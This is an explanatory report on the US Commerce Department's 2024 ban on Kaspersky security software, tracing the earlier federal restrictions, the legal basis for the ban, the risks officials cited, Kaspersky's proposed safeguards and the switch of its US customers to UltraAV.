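# The 2024 US Commerce Department ban on Kaspersky software

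## Kaspersky's software, earlier US restrictions and the Commerce Department's new power, 2017 to 2021

On 20 June 2024 the US Commerce Department announced that it would bar the Russian cybersecurity company Kaspersky from selling antivirus and other security software to customers in the United States, and from updating the copies they already had. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the decision as a final determination, the binding ruling that ends a review under Executive Order 13873. That 2019 order lets the department block technology with links to a foreign adversary. The determination was the department's first, according to the law firm Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination*. Federal agencies had stopped using Kaspersky's products years earlier, and the 2024 ban extended the restrictions to households and private companies.

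### How antivirus software works

An antivirus program finds and removes malicious software (malware) on a device. Some malware hides deep in the operating system, so the antivirus program needs at least as much authority over the machine as the malware has. It gets this through kernel-level access, which lets it run in the core of the operating system and read or change almost anything on the device. Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* acknowledged that the company's software can see any file on the systems it protects, and that competitors' products can do the same.

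An antivirus program recognises much of what it finds by signatures, which are patterns that match known malware. As new malware appears, the vendor's analysts keep writing new signatures and the program keeps downloading them. It downloads changes to its own code the same way. Customers who install antivirus software therefore accept an ongoing connection to the vendor, and the vendor chooses what to send through it.

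Devices that take part in Kaspersky Security Network (KSN), the company's cloud service, also send back reports of suspicious files and applications for analysis. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*, the data can include a device's IP address and physical location, its hardware and software, downloaded files, certain websites visited and the names of user accounts. If the user has also turned on automatic sample submission, the program uploads the suspicious file itself. This benefits customers, because Kaspersky can use malware found on one machine to create a signature that protects all the others.

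The same features could be used for spying. Signatures determine which files the program treats as suspicious, and they can instruct it to send matching files to the vendor. An analyst could write a signature that matches a code name in a document instead of malware. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States* (2018), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts other possible abuses that a federal cybersecurity centre listed in 2017: the software could deliberately ignore a malicious file, install malicious code disguised as a security update, or withhold an update that a machine needed.

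Kaspersky answered that one group of employees writes signatures and another reviews and releases them. It also said that outside researchers and competitors routinely analyse the released signatures, so a dubious one would have come to light. That is a reasonable check, though it depends on outsiders examining the right signature and understanding its purpose. The centre's list applied to antivirus products in general, but the question of who might be able to give the vendor orders set Kaspersky apart.

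### The company

Eugene Kaspersky, a Russian national who lives in Russia, founded Kaspersky in 1997 and runs it from Moscow. He is its chief executive and majority owner. By 2017 the company claimed more than 400 million users. Its American arm, Kaspersky Lab, Inc., is a Massachusetts corporation owned by Kaspersky Labs Limited, a British holding company that, according to BIS, is headquartered in Moscow. A Swiss subsidiary of the British company sells licences to American users through the Kaspersky website. AO Kaspersky Lab, a company organised under Russian law, owns the software's intellectual property.

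An American buyer could deal entirely with a Massachusetts company while a Russian company held the rights to the code and a large staff in Russia worked on the code.

### The federal ban of 2017

American officials began to raise concerns about Kaspersky publicly in early 2017, after Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. In May, the heads of six intelligence agencies told a Senate committee that they would not be comfortable with Kaspersky software on their own computers. In July, the government's purchasing agency removed the company from its list of approved vendors. Eugene Kaspersky wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that month to offer help with any investigation, and DHS replied in August that it would be in touch.

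The company heard nothing more until DHS issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01 on 13 September 2017. The directive gave federal agencies 30 days to find Kaspersky-branded products on their systems, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to start removing them. It exempted national security systems and certain other military and intelligence systems. Fourteen agencies reported finding the products.

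DHS gave several reasons. Antivirus software has broad access to the computers it runs on, which an attacker can exploit, and Kaspersky's software transferred users' data to servers in Russia or accessible from there. Russia had already attacked US government systems. Company officials had ties to Russian intelligence; Eugene Kaspersky had graduated from an institute sponsored by the KGB, the Soviet security service, and had worked for the Russian defence ministry. Russian law also lets the Federal Security Service (FSB), the KGB's main successor, intercept traffic on Russian networks and compel companies to assist it. Peter Maggs, a law professor at the University of Illinois, wrote a report for DHS that supported its reading of that law.

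DHS did not accuse Kaspersky of spying. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke wrote that the risks existed whether or not anyone had already used the products maliciously, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia observed that the directive did not rest on a finding of disloyalty or wrongdoing. Duke said that classified information further supported her decision, but nobody outside the government can assess that information. Kaspersky replied in November that it had no improper relationship with the Russian government and that DHS had relied on anonymous and uncorroborated press reports. Duke left the directive unchanged in December.

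Congress meanwhile passed a broader ban in the defence authorisation act for 2018. Both houses approved the act in mid-November, and the President signed it a few days after Duke's final decision. From 1 October 2018, section 1634 barred every part of the federal government from using any hardware, software or services that Kaspersky had developed or provided, in whole or in part. It made no exception for national security systems.

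Kaspersky sued twice, once against the directive and once against the statute. It argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law in which the legislature punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution prohibits. The district court dismissed both suits in May 2018, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissals that November. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, accepted that the law singled the company out but found that it was not punishment, because Congress had a genuine interest in protecting federal computers and the statute amounted to a customer switching suppliers. Kaspersky had suggested less severe options, such as an expiry date or a condition that it stop operating in Russia. The court thought that these would either protect federal systems less well or barely reduce the burden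 on the company. The suit against the directive failed because, with the statute in force, striking down the directive would have changed nothing for Kaspersky.

Both cases ended before trial, so no court tested the facts. Tatel said he had consulted the congressional record as evidence of what Congress had heard, not as proof that it was true. The judges ruled that Congress could act on a risk before any harm occurred, so they did not need to decide whether Kaspersky had ever helped Russian intelligence.

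### The NSA files

The most serious allegation of actual misuse came from newspapers. In early October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had taken highly classified files home. According to the report, Russian hackers stole the files in 2015 after Kaspersky's software detected the files on the contractor's computer.

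A second story followed within days. *How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) reported that Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network and watched Russian government hackers use its software to search computers worldwide for the code names of American intelligence programmes. *More on Kaspersky and the Stolen NSA Attack Tools*, by the security writer Schneier (2017), quoted the New York Times's account that the Israelis gave the NSA screenshots as proof. *Israel hacked Kaspersky Lab, tipped off US about Russian hackers, report says* (Rogers, 2017) noted that the Times's sources were current and former officials who spoke anonymously. Readers therefore had to trust these officials' account of the screenshots.

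Kaspersky searched its own records and published its findings. In September 2014, its analysts were looking for tools used by the Equation Group, a hacking operation that the press and some researchers had linked to the NSA. Their signatures for these tools repeatedly triggered alerts on a home computer whose internet address pointed to the Baltimore area. Kaspersky said in its preliminary findings that KSN and automatic sample submission were both switched on. Over about two months, the software detected 37 distinct files and uploaded material that included a compressed archive. The archive contained Equation malware, what looked like the malware's source code and four Word documents with classification markings. The company said the software had taken the documents only because they were in the same archive as the malware. An analyst reported the discovery to Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered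 the archive deleted. The company kept the malware samples and found no sign that the files had left its network.

Kaspersky also proposed another way Russians might have got the files. On 4 October 2014 the computer's owner ran a pirated copy of Microsoft Office that contained a backdoor, and must have switched off the antivirus to run it. On the screenshots, the company said it had found no signature aimed at classification markings. It had found a 2015 signature containing the word "secret", which an analyst had written to catch malware that searched for files with that word. The company suggested, while admitting it was a guess, that an intruder watching the analyst's screen could have misread the signature's purpose.

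The accounts partly agree. Kaspersky acknowledged that its software copied documents with classification markings from a private American computer to the company's systems, an admission that is credible because it hurt the company. Both sides also agree that Kaspersky's network was breached. The company disclosed an intrusion in 2015, which it named Duqu 2.0, and said it had found no other. Unnamed officials allege that Russian intelligence obtained the files through Kaspersky and used its software as a search tool. Kaspersky's denial also has a weakness, because the company investigated itself from records it controlled and had deleted the archive, though it said it used analysts of non-Russian origin working outside Russia and offered the data for an independent audit. Even if the allegations are true, they do not show whether the company cooperated or Russian agents exploited its systems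 without its knowledge.

An NSA developer received 66 months in prison in 2018 for keeping top secret material at home in Maryland between 2010 and March 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*. The announcement does not mention Kaspersky or how any of the material might have reached Russia.

To win back trust, Kaspersky announced in May 2018 that it would move part of its operation to Switzerland. It would store and process data there from users in the United States, Europe and several other countries, and compile its software for foreign markets there. Kaspersky reported in November 2020 that the data move was complete, and BIS later accepted that threat data from North American users was stored on Swiss servers. The move kept stored data off machines in Russia, but developers in Moscow still wrote code, and a server's location does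 not by itself determine who can log in to it.

### Executive Order 13873

None of the 2017 measures restricted private buyers. The directive rested on a law about federal information systems, and the statute covered the government's own use. Tatel stressed that everyone else remained free to buy Kaspersky's products. Those other buyers accounted for nearly all of the company's US sales. Federal licences in September 2017 were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03 per cent of its American subsidiary's annual US sales, which implies annual sales of around $180 million.

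President Trump signed Executive Order 13873 on 15 May 2019. The order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, regulate or forbid dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Trump declared such an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which covers most hardware, software and online services. The order names no company or country and leaves the Commerce Secretary to identify them.

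The U.S. Department of Commerce published the working rules, *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2021), on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term. They took effect on 22 March under President Biden, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Biden Administration Carries Forward Trump Era Executive Order* (2021). The rules list six foreign adversaries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro.

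The department can prohibit a transaction only if it meets two tests. The first is coverage, which means the transaction must fall under US jurisdiction, involve a foreign interest in property, take place or remain pending on or after 19 January 2021, and concern a listed kind of technology, such as products for use in critical infrastructure or internet software with more than a million American users. The supplier must also be under a foreign adversary's ownership, control, jurisdiction or direction. Any company organised under the laws of a listed country meets that last condition, regardless of its ownership or conduct.

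The second test is whether the transaction poses an "undue or unacceptable risk". The order names three forms: an undue risk of sabotage or subversion of ICTS in the United States, an undue risk of catastrophic effects on critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or an otherwise unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans. The rules list ten criteria for judging this, including the product's technical capabilities, the adversary's degree of control, the conduct of those involved, and the severity and likelihood of the possible harm. The rules do not require proof that the supplier has already caused harm.

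The 2021 procedure runs as follows:

1. Another agency refers a transaction to the Commerce Secretary, or the Secretary takes one up unprompted. The Secretary accepts the referral, rejects it or asks for more information.
2. The department reviews the transaction against the criteria. It can subpoena documents and testimony.
3. The Secretary consults other agency heads, including those of the Treasury and the State, Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments.
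4. If the risk test is met, the Secretary issues an initial determination, an unclassified written decision that proposes either a ban or mitigation measures, meaning changes that would reduce the risk enough to let the transaction go ahead.
5. The company has 30 days to dispute the decision or offer remedies, such as a corporate reorganisation or an outside compliance monitor.
6. The Secretary considers the reply and seeks consensus among the agency heads. If they disagree, the President gives direction.
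7. The Secretary issues a final determination that prohibits the transaction, permits it or permits it with conditions. The deadline is 180 days after the review begins, unless the Secretary states in writing that it needs longer.

The company can argue its case, but on unequal terms. It has no right to see the information behind the initial determination, and if it later goes to court, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone. A final rule of the same name, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), revised the procedure from February 2025, after the Kaspersky case was over.

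The order applies to the purchase, installation or use of ICTS by "any person" subject to US jurisdiction, which includes households as well as federal agencies, and it overrides existing contracts. Under the 2021 rules, each software update can also count as a separate transaction. The department could therefore block an antivirus program's signature updates without cancelling customers' licences, and the program would soon stop recognising new malware.

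## The investigation and the reasons for the ban, August 2021 to June 2024

### From referral to decision

The case began on 25 August 2021, five months after the new rules took effect, when the Justice Department asked the Commerce Department to review Kaspersky's sales of antivirus and cybersecurity software to Americans. Commerce first confirmed that the rules covered those sales because a Russian company owned the code, the software could handle customers' sensitive personal data, and some customers worked in critical infrastructure.

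Nine months later, on 25 May 2022, the department sent Kaspersky a subpoena. Other authorities had already reacted to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began that February. The Federal Communications Commission added Kaspersky's security products to its list of national security threats in March, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Biden Administration Considers Imposing Sanctions on Kaspersky Labs* quotes a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that pressure on Russian companies to help the FSB "may increase in a time of war". The final determination does not mention the war.

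At Kaspersky's request, officials met its representatives on 7 July and 1 September 2022. The ICTS programme became part of BIS that year, and the bureau's Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS) ran the review. Investigators studied Kaspersky's documents, unclassified information from other agencies and public sources, including commercial databases. On 5 October 2023, after consulting the other agencies, the department served Kaspersky with an initial determination proposing a ban. The department did not publish the determination, as Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024) notes.

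The rules allow a company 30 days to reply, but Kaspersky had 90. It briefed officials on 7 December, and they told it to put everything in writing by 3 January 2024. Kaspersky submitted its response on time, disputing the evidence and offering mitigation measures. Officials sent follow-up questions on 9 January, and the company answered by 12 January. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the company supplied arguments but no material evidence that the department had not already considered.

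Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo signed the final determination on 14 June 2024, and the department announced it on 20 June. The review took far longer than the 180 days the rules normally allow, though the Secretary may extend that limit.

### Russian jurisdiction and the duty to assist the FSB

The department's first finding was that the Russian government could give Kaspersky orders. It based this on the company's Russian developers, Russian-held intellectual property and Russian chief executive. BIS wrote that Kaspersky therefore had to comply with "any Russian government request for assistance or information". Russia could use that authority to access data on American devices, or to plant malware through signature and code updates. Kaspersky did not dispute that it was under Russian jurisdiction or that it had to comply with FSB requests.

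On Russian law, BIS cited the report that Peter Maggs had written for DHS in December 2017. Maggs relied partly on Federal Law No. 40-FZ, which governs the FSB, and No. 144-FZ, on investigative operations. He thought the latter might require companies to install FSB equipment for obtaining information stored on computers. The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, quoted his further conclusion that Kaspersky was an "organizer of dissemination of information on the Internet", which would oblige it to store users' data in Russia for the authorities. It would also have to let the FSB monitor traffic between its Russian computers and its customers.

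Kaspersky commissioned a rebuttal from Kaj Hober, a law professor at Uppsala University in Sweden. In *Report of Prof Dr Kaj Hober*, dated January 2019, he argued that because Kaspersky did not run a service through which internet users exchange messages, it was not an "organizer" and did not have the special duties of communications providers. He found nothing in No. 144-FZ about installing FSB equipment. But he accepted that Article 15 of No. 40-FZ obliges private companies, Russian and foreign, to assist the FSB if it asks, within the limits the law sets. Christopher Krebs, then head of cybersecurity at DHS, responded that the department stood by Maggs's analysis, as Lyngaas reported for the news site CyberScoop.

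Hober conceded most of what BIS needed. If the FSB can require Kaspersky's help, it matters less whether Kaspersky is also one of the companies with standing duties to store data and install equipment. BIS and Hober still differ over the limits of the FSB's power. BIS wrote of "any" request, while Hober held that only demands within the FSB's legal powers are binding and that a company can appeal to prosecutors and the courts. He cited no case in which a company had successfully resisted the FSB that way. A government can also apply pressure outside the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia included this possibility in its summary of the case against the company in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. et al v. Department of Homeland Security et al* (2018).

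Kaspersky responded to this finding by proposing two changes to its American operations and staffing. BIS replied that the American business would remain tied to the foreign one and that employees abroad, including in Russia, could still log in to the systems. The FSB could still have given orders to engineers in Moscow even with new managers in Massachusetts.

### Access to users' data

Second, BIS found that Russia could use the software to find and collect sensitive data on American devices. Kaspersky employed several thousand people in Russia and elsewhere to write source code, compile signatures and manage threat data. BIS reasoned that these employees knew the software's weaknesses and could exploit them on customers' machines. They could also alter the program on a device to send data to servers in Russia, or to servers that people in Russia could access. Kaspersky could collect files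 more selectively through KSN, because it could make daily changes to the indicators that determine which files are collected.

Other companies also built Kaspersky's code into their own products or sold it under their own brands. Buyers of this white-labelled software might not know who had written it, and could install it on a network that held sensitive data. In the determination, BIS treated this as making the data risk worse, and in its press release it listed it as a fourth reason for the ban. This also helps explain the ban's breadth, since customers who avoided Kaspersky-branded products could still be running the company's code.

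Kaspersky denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data about Americans. It said its staff in Russia saw only aggregated statistics or data that they could not link to a particular person. BIS replied that these restrictions were internal policies, which Kaspersky's leaders could change at will and its engineers could get around by designing flaws into the code. BIS also doubted that the data was anonymous, because the company's licence terms allowed the software to collect device identifiers, registration details, locations and images, which together could identify someone. Some services could locate a lost device and operate its camera. The licence that BIS cited for these functions was for Kaspersky's Android app, so it is better evidence about phones than about office computers.

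Kaspersky proposed several technical and operational measures against this risk. BIS wrote that none of them, alone or in combination, was "completely effective", and that they did not adequately address flaws in source code written mostly outside the United States. Complete effectiveness is a demanding test, because no security measure removes a risk entirely. The rules allow the department to accept measures that reduce a risk enough. Elsewhere in the determination, BIS wrote more mildly that the proposals were "not sufficient", but it did not explain in the published text how much protection would have been enough.

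### Malicious updates and withheld signatures

The third finding was that Kaspersky's employees could use the software's kernel-level access to install malicious tools on customers' computers on Russian orders, or let Russian agents do so. They could also delay signature updates for selected customers, leaving their computers open to known malware.

Kaspersky replied that it had several safeguards to keep malicious code out of its products. BIS answered that Russia would not need to put malicious code in them. Kaspersky could see what software its customers' devices were running, and its worldwide scanning gave it early knowledge of unpublished vulnerabilities in other companies' programs. It could pass this information to Russian hackers, who would know which machines to attack and how. This is BIS's best argument against relying on code inspection, because inspecting Kaspersky's code would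 not reveal an attack made through another company's program.

The company also defended the product's quality. A month after the ban, Eugene Kaspersky pointed in the company's *A shield of trust* to the software's results in independent tests, including against ransomware, and to his researchers' exposure of state-sponsored spying campaigns. BIS had already declined to decide the case on those grounds. It wrote that even if the software made its customers safer, it did not necessarily make the country safer, because Russia might use the software strategically.

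An antivirus program can protect thousands of machines from criminals and still give a hostile government a way into a power company during a crisis. Weighing that benefit against the risk would require estimates of how likely Russia was to use the access and how much protection customers would lose by switching, but BIS published neither.

### The framework that Kaspersky offered

Kaspersky argued that independent checks could manage these risks without a ban. Its public affairs chief, Yuliya Shlychkova, described two streams for outsiders to inspect, in TechRadar's *Kaspersky offered third-party review of code before ban from US markets*: the data that devices send to the company and the data that the company sends to devices. Eugene Kaspersky's post sets out the scheme in more detail and says that the company submitted the same measures to the department. It would have worked as follows:

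1. *Local data processing.* Kaspersky would store and process American users' data in the United States or a close ally, under the control of people subject to that country's law. Technical barriers would restrict access by employees elsewhere. A local team would analyse malware and write signatures. The company said it already ran one of its services this way in Saudi Arabia.
2. *Outside review of collected data.* An authorised third party would periodically examine what arrived from users' devices. It would check that the data contained no personal or protected information and that Kaspersky used it only against threats.
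3. *Outside review of code and updates.* An independent organisation that reported to the local regulator would inspect software changes and signature updates. In the strictest version it would work in real time and could block anything before it reached customers. The reviewer would have the full source code and its history.
4. *A reviewer's signature.* The reviewer would digitally sign each approved update, to show that nobody had altered it afterwards. It would also have a copy of Kaspersky's build system, so that it could compile the code itself and compare the result with what the company shipped.

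In this hypothetical case, the strictest version is in force and the FSB orders Kaspersky to act against an American power company that uses its software. The table tests each measure against three possible orders. The verdicts are inferences from Eugene Kaspersky's description. BIS published no such test, but it reached the same overall conclusion about withheld signatures.

| Measure | Send out the company's data | Ship a malicious update | Withhold a signature |
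|---|---|---|---|
| Local data processing | Makes it harder | Little effect | Helps in part |
| Review of collected data | May detect it | No effect | Little effect |
| Blocking review of code and updates | Makes it harder | Makes it much harder | No effect |
| Reviewer's signature and independent build | Prevents changes after review | Prevents changes after review | No effect |

Local processing would do the most to protect data, provided that the access barriers held, because staff in Moscow could no longer log in and copy it. The FSB could tell Kaspersky to make the software send files somewhere else, but that change would have to pass the code review. A misleading signature would be harder to catch, because a reviewer who saw one like the 2015 signature containing the word "secret" would have to judge whether it was meant to find malware or documents. The person checking incoming data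 might notice the wrong files, but only after Kaspersky had received them.

The framework looks strong against a malicious update. The reviewer could block obvious malware, and the signature would stop Kaspersky from swapping in different code later, as long as customers' devices refused unsigned updates. A deliberate flaw that resembled an ordinary programming mistake might still get through. BIS's concern about source code written abroad applies to such a flaw, but BIS does not explain in its published determination why the risk would remain unacceptable when a reviewer had the complete code and could block it.

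The framework's main gap is that it does not prevent Kaspersky from withholding a signature, because a reviewer can only act on updates the company sends. Local analysts could write signatures for malware they found on American machines, but they would still depend on colleagues abroad for threats that had first appeared elsewhere. BIS made the same basic objection, writing that the company's measures did not address intentional withholding. A reviewer could expose selective delays by checking that American customers received the same signatures as everyone else, but Eugene Kaspersky's post does not mention such a check. Requiring approval before each new signature's release would itself add some delay.

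The framework also leaves much of BIS's point about tips to hackers unanswered. Local storage could keep the list of American devices out of Moscow, but Kaspersky's researchers there would still learn of new vulnerabilities from the rest of the world. Eugene Kaspersky claimed only that the framework could address "most" supply-chain risks.

He wrote that the department had "simply ignored" the proposal, which is hard to reconcile with officials' request for more details about it on 9 January 2024. He then complained that they had examined it to find an excuse to reject it, which implies that they did read it. BIS says it assessed every measure separately and in combination. Raimondo told reporters that the department had explored "every option at our disposal", according to The Record's *US to ban Kaspersky Lab software nationwide later this year*.

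BIS withheld Appendix A of the determination, which contains its detailed assessment of the measures, because the appendix includes confidential business information. Outsiders know that BIS rejected the measures and broadly why, but they cannot judge how carefully BIS tested them. The appendix is addressed to Kaspersky, so the company has presumably read it, but Eugene Kaspersky's post rebuts none of the appendix's specific arguments.

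### The evidence of misuse

The published determination contains no example of Kaspersky misusing its software for Russia, and the rules did not require one. BIS relied on what the software could do, what Russian law required and how Russia had behaved. It supported the last point with 2020 US charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over destructive malware attacks. Those charges support the claim that Russia attacks computer networks, but they do not connect Kaspersky to the attacks.

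Government lawyers had defended the federal ban in similar terms. The Department of Homeland Security's *Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Application for a Preliminary Injunction* (2018) acknowledged that most of the risky features were common to commercial antivirus software, but argued that the law on federal systems required only "the possibility of danger". The lawyers distinguished Kaspersky by its connections, writing that its technicians worked beside the FSB's on investigations and that its chief lawyer had served in the KGB. The Internet Governance Project objected that the court record showed no cooperation with Russia against customers, and that other governments could use the same reasoning to ban American software. That objection has force against the technical part of the case. Russia's record and the duty to assist the FSB partly answer it, but the United States also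 runs intelligence operations, and other governments might see little difference.

Kaspersky (2024) said that the department had acted on "the present geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns". A senior Commerce official told reporters on the day of the announcement that the danger was "more than just a theoretical threat". CyberScoop's *Biden administration bans sale of Kaspersky software in US* reported that the official would not give specific examples but said that the company's American customers included local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to The Record, the official also said that Russia was either already using Kaspersky or would be willing to, a claim that does not require Russia to have ever used the company.

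American intelligence agencies made a much stronger allegation, which, if true, means that misuse had already happened. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Kaspersky Lab Products Expose US Users' Data to Russian Intelligence Collection* is a one-page assessment dated September 2023, the month before the initial determination. It alleges that former Russian intelligence officers at Kaspersky, including its founder, give serving officers data that identifies clients. The assessment dates the company's alignment with Russian law enforcement and intelligence services to at least 2015, but gives no date for the alleged sharing. It also identifies nobody except the founder, gives no example of such sharing and does not explain the basis for the allegation. BIS did not cite the assessment in the determination, although the bureau's web page *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition* refers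 readers to a public threat assessment from the Director of National Intelligence.

The assessment also says that Kaspersky's products route "all client data" through its cloud network or Russian internet providers. BIS made a narrower claim, that devices taking part in KSN send data about suspicious files and that Swiss servers store the threat data from North America. This difference is a reason to treat the one-page assessment with caution. The agencies may have strong classified evidence for the allegation, but the public has not seen any.

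On the day it announced the ban, BIS also placed three Kaspersky companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it. BIS cited their "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities" in support of Russia's cyber intelligence goals. To list an organisation, officials need reasonable cause based on "specific and articulable facts", which suggests that they had something more definite than Russian law and the design of antivirus software. BIS did not publish those facts. Cooperation could cover many activities, and BIS did not say in the announcement that any of them involved American customers' data.

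In July 2026, Denis Obrezko, a Russian whom Thailand had extradited to the United States, pleaded not guilty in Boston to conspiring in a cyber espionage campaign, according to GDN Online's *Russian man refutes US cyber spying accusation*. He had worked for the FSB from 2012 to 2017, according to an FBI affidavit reported by RFE/RL. Kaspersky confirmed that it had employed a man of that name from 2017 to 2019 and said the charges could not relate to his job there. The alleged hacking took place after he had left, according to Hiru News. His career fits the intelligence agencies' claim that Kaspersky hired former Russian intelligence officers, but he is not charged with misusing the company's software or passing on its customers' data.

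## What the ban prohibits and what happened when it took effect, from June 2024

### The terms

The final determination covers Kaspersky's antivirus software, its other cybersecurity products and services, and the white-labelled software that other companies build from its code. A product falls under the ban if Kaspersky designed, developed, made or supplied any part of it. BIS listed affected products in an appendix but said the list was not exhaustive.

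The restrictions began on two dates, each time at midnight Eastern time as the day started:

| Activity | Who must stop | From |
|---|---|---|
| Making new agreements with US persons for the covered products | Kaspersky | 20 July 2024 |
| Sending signature updates and changes to the program's code | Kaspersky | 29 September 2024 |
| Running KSN in the United States or on a US person's systems | Kaspersky | 29 September 2024 |
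| Reselling the software | Anyone in the United States, and US persons anywhere | 29 September 2024 |
| Building the software into other products or services | Anyone in the United States, and US persons anywhere | 29 September 2024 |
| Licensing the software for resale or integration | Anyone in the United States, and US persons anywhere | 29 September 2024 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security let updates continue until late September to give existing customers time to find a replacement. The July deadline applied only to Kaspersky, so American resellers had ten more weeks to stop selling its software.

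"Kaspersky" here means the American subsidiary, its parent companies, its other affiliates and any successor. Campus Technology's *Federal Ban of Kaspersky Sales Cites 'Unacceptable' Security Risk* (2024) quotes the department's definition of "US persons", which covers American citizens, permanent residents and businesses wherever they are, along with the foreign branches of companies organised under US law. In principle, Kaspersky can sell antivirus software to a German in Berlin but not to an American living there.

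Anyone who violates the ban, attempts or conspires to do so, or causes a knowing violation faces civil penalties. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful conduct, including wilfully helping someone else break the ban. The determination gives no maximum fine or prison term and refers to the ICTS rules instead.

BIS exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence, its security training, and consulting that is "purely informational or educational in nature". Kaspersky (2024) said it would keep offering these services in the United States. The exemption fits the reasons for the ban, because a training course or a report on a hacking group does not give Kaspersky kernel-level access to anyone's computer. It is less clear how the exemption applies to incident response, which is also on the exempt list, because investigating a break-in often requires access to the affected systems, and the word "purely"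 seems to limit the exemption to advice.

### Why using an installed copy stayed legal

The Bureau of Industry and Security stated on the day of the announcement that people and businesses who kept using Kaspersky products would face no legal penalties under the determination. They would, however, bear all the risks of doing so, and the department strongly encouraged them to switch. Federal agencies remained under their own earlier ban. Many accounts wrongly describe the 2024 ban as a ban on using the software, including an Associated Press story in Fortune (2024), which reported that the department had "banned the use" of it in the country.

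Executive Order 13873 also covers installation and use, so the department could have banned those too. It chose the restriction that was easiest to enforce, since officials can monitor one vendor and its resellers with far less effort than the computers of perhaps a million households.

Because of the restriction on supply, copies still installed after September 2024 miss new signatures and fixes for any flaws in their code, which leaves their owners more exposed to ordinary criminals. But a copy that has lost its connection to Kaspersky poses less of the Russian threat that BIS described, since the company can no longer send it a malicious update or use KSN to collect files from it.

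### Export controls and sanctions

Two other measures accompanied the ban, and news reports often treated all three as one. One of them, the Entity List, restricts exports to Kaspersky, whereas the ban stops the company's software from coming into the country. The Federal Register's *Additions to the Entity List* (2024) names AO Kaspersky Lab and OOO Kaspersky Group in Moscow and Kaspersky Labs Limited in London. Since 24 June 2024, anyone who wants to send these companies goods, software or technology subject to US export rules has needed a licence, and officials review applications with a presumption of refusal. A committee of several departments can add a name to the list by majority vote, but removing one requires a unanimous vote.

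On 21 June, the day after the announcement, the Treasury froze any US assets of twelve Kaspersky executives and generally prohibited Americans from doing business with them, according to its *Treasury Sanctions Kaspersky Lab Leadership in Response to Continued Cybersecurity Risks*. The twelve include the chief operating officer, the chief technology officer, the chief legal officer, and the heads of human resources and corporate communications. The legal ground was that they worked in the technology sector of the Russian economy, so the Treasury did not have to show that any of them had spied or helped someone else to spy. It did not accuse any of them individually of doing so.

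The Treasury stated that it had not sanctioned the company, its parent, its subsidiaries or Eugene Kaspersky. Under the sanctions rules, Americans must also treat a company as blocked if sanctioned people together own at least half of it. BIS describes Eugene Kaspersky as the majority owner, so sanctions on him would have blocked the company too, and Americans could not have bought even its exempt training courses. The twelve sanctioned executives cannot together own half of the company if he holds the majority, so the sanctions on them did not block it. The Treasury did not explain in its announcement why it left him out.

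### The withdrawal and the switch to UltraAV

Kaspersky had operated in the United States for almost 20 years. In mid-July 2024 it said it would wind down its US business from 20 July and eliminate its American jobs. Fortune reported that the company did not immediately say how many people would lose their jobs. Kaspersky stopped selling before the July deadline and continued to serve existing customers.

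Those customers needed another antivirus program by the end of September. Kaspersky arranged for them to get UltraAV, a little-known American product from Pango Group. Kaspersky had already licensed a Pango service for its own security bundle. Pango had become a separate company only on 3 September, when the consumer security firm Aura split in two. About one million customers were to move, according to an Axios figure cited in SecurityWeek's *One Million US Kaspersky Customers Transferred to Pango’s UltraAV*. The companies did not disclose the price.

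UltraAV was similar to Kaspersky's software. It added identity theft insurance and alerts about suspicious transactions, but had no equivalent of Kaspersky's webcam and online payment protection. Customers were to pay the same price they had paid Kaspersky, which had stopped billing them in June.

Mac and Android users were to receive an email when they could set up the new program. On Windows computers, Kaspersky released an update in waves from 17 September that automatically replaced its own antivirus program with UltraAV. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reports that many people discovered this only when they found an unfamiliar program running on their computer. They complained that nobody had asked for their consent and that they could not stop the process once it had begun. Some said UltraAV crashed, or came back after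 they had uninstalled it and restarted the computer.

Both companies replied that they had given notice. The Pango Group's *Statement on Kaspersky U.S. Customers Transition to UltraAV* (2024) says that Kaspersky began telling customers on 5 September, by email where it had a valid address and otherwise through the program, customers' account pages and its website. Customers who objected could avoid receiving UltraAV by cancelling their subscription beforehand. Kaspersky said US rules required it to shut down its products and that it had found a trusted partner to keep customers protected. Pango argued that most people give little attention to their antivirus software, and that any extra step would have left many of them without protection.

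Customers were notified, but the notices did not make clear how UltraAV would be installed. Pango told customers on its website that "no action is required" and that UltraAV would be active when the transition was complete. Customers could easily have taken this to mean that they would later be invited to install it. Cancelling in advance was a fair option only for people who understood what would happen if they didn't.

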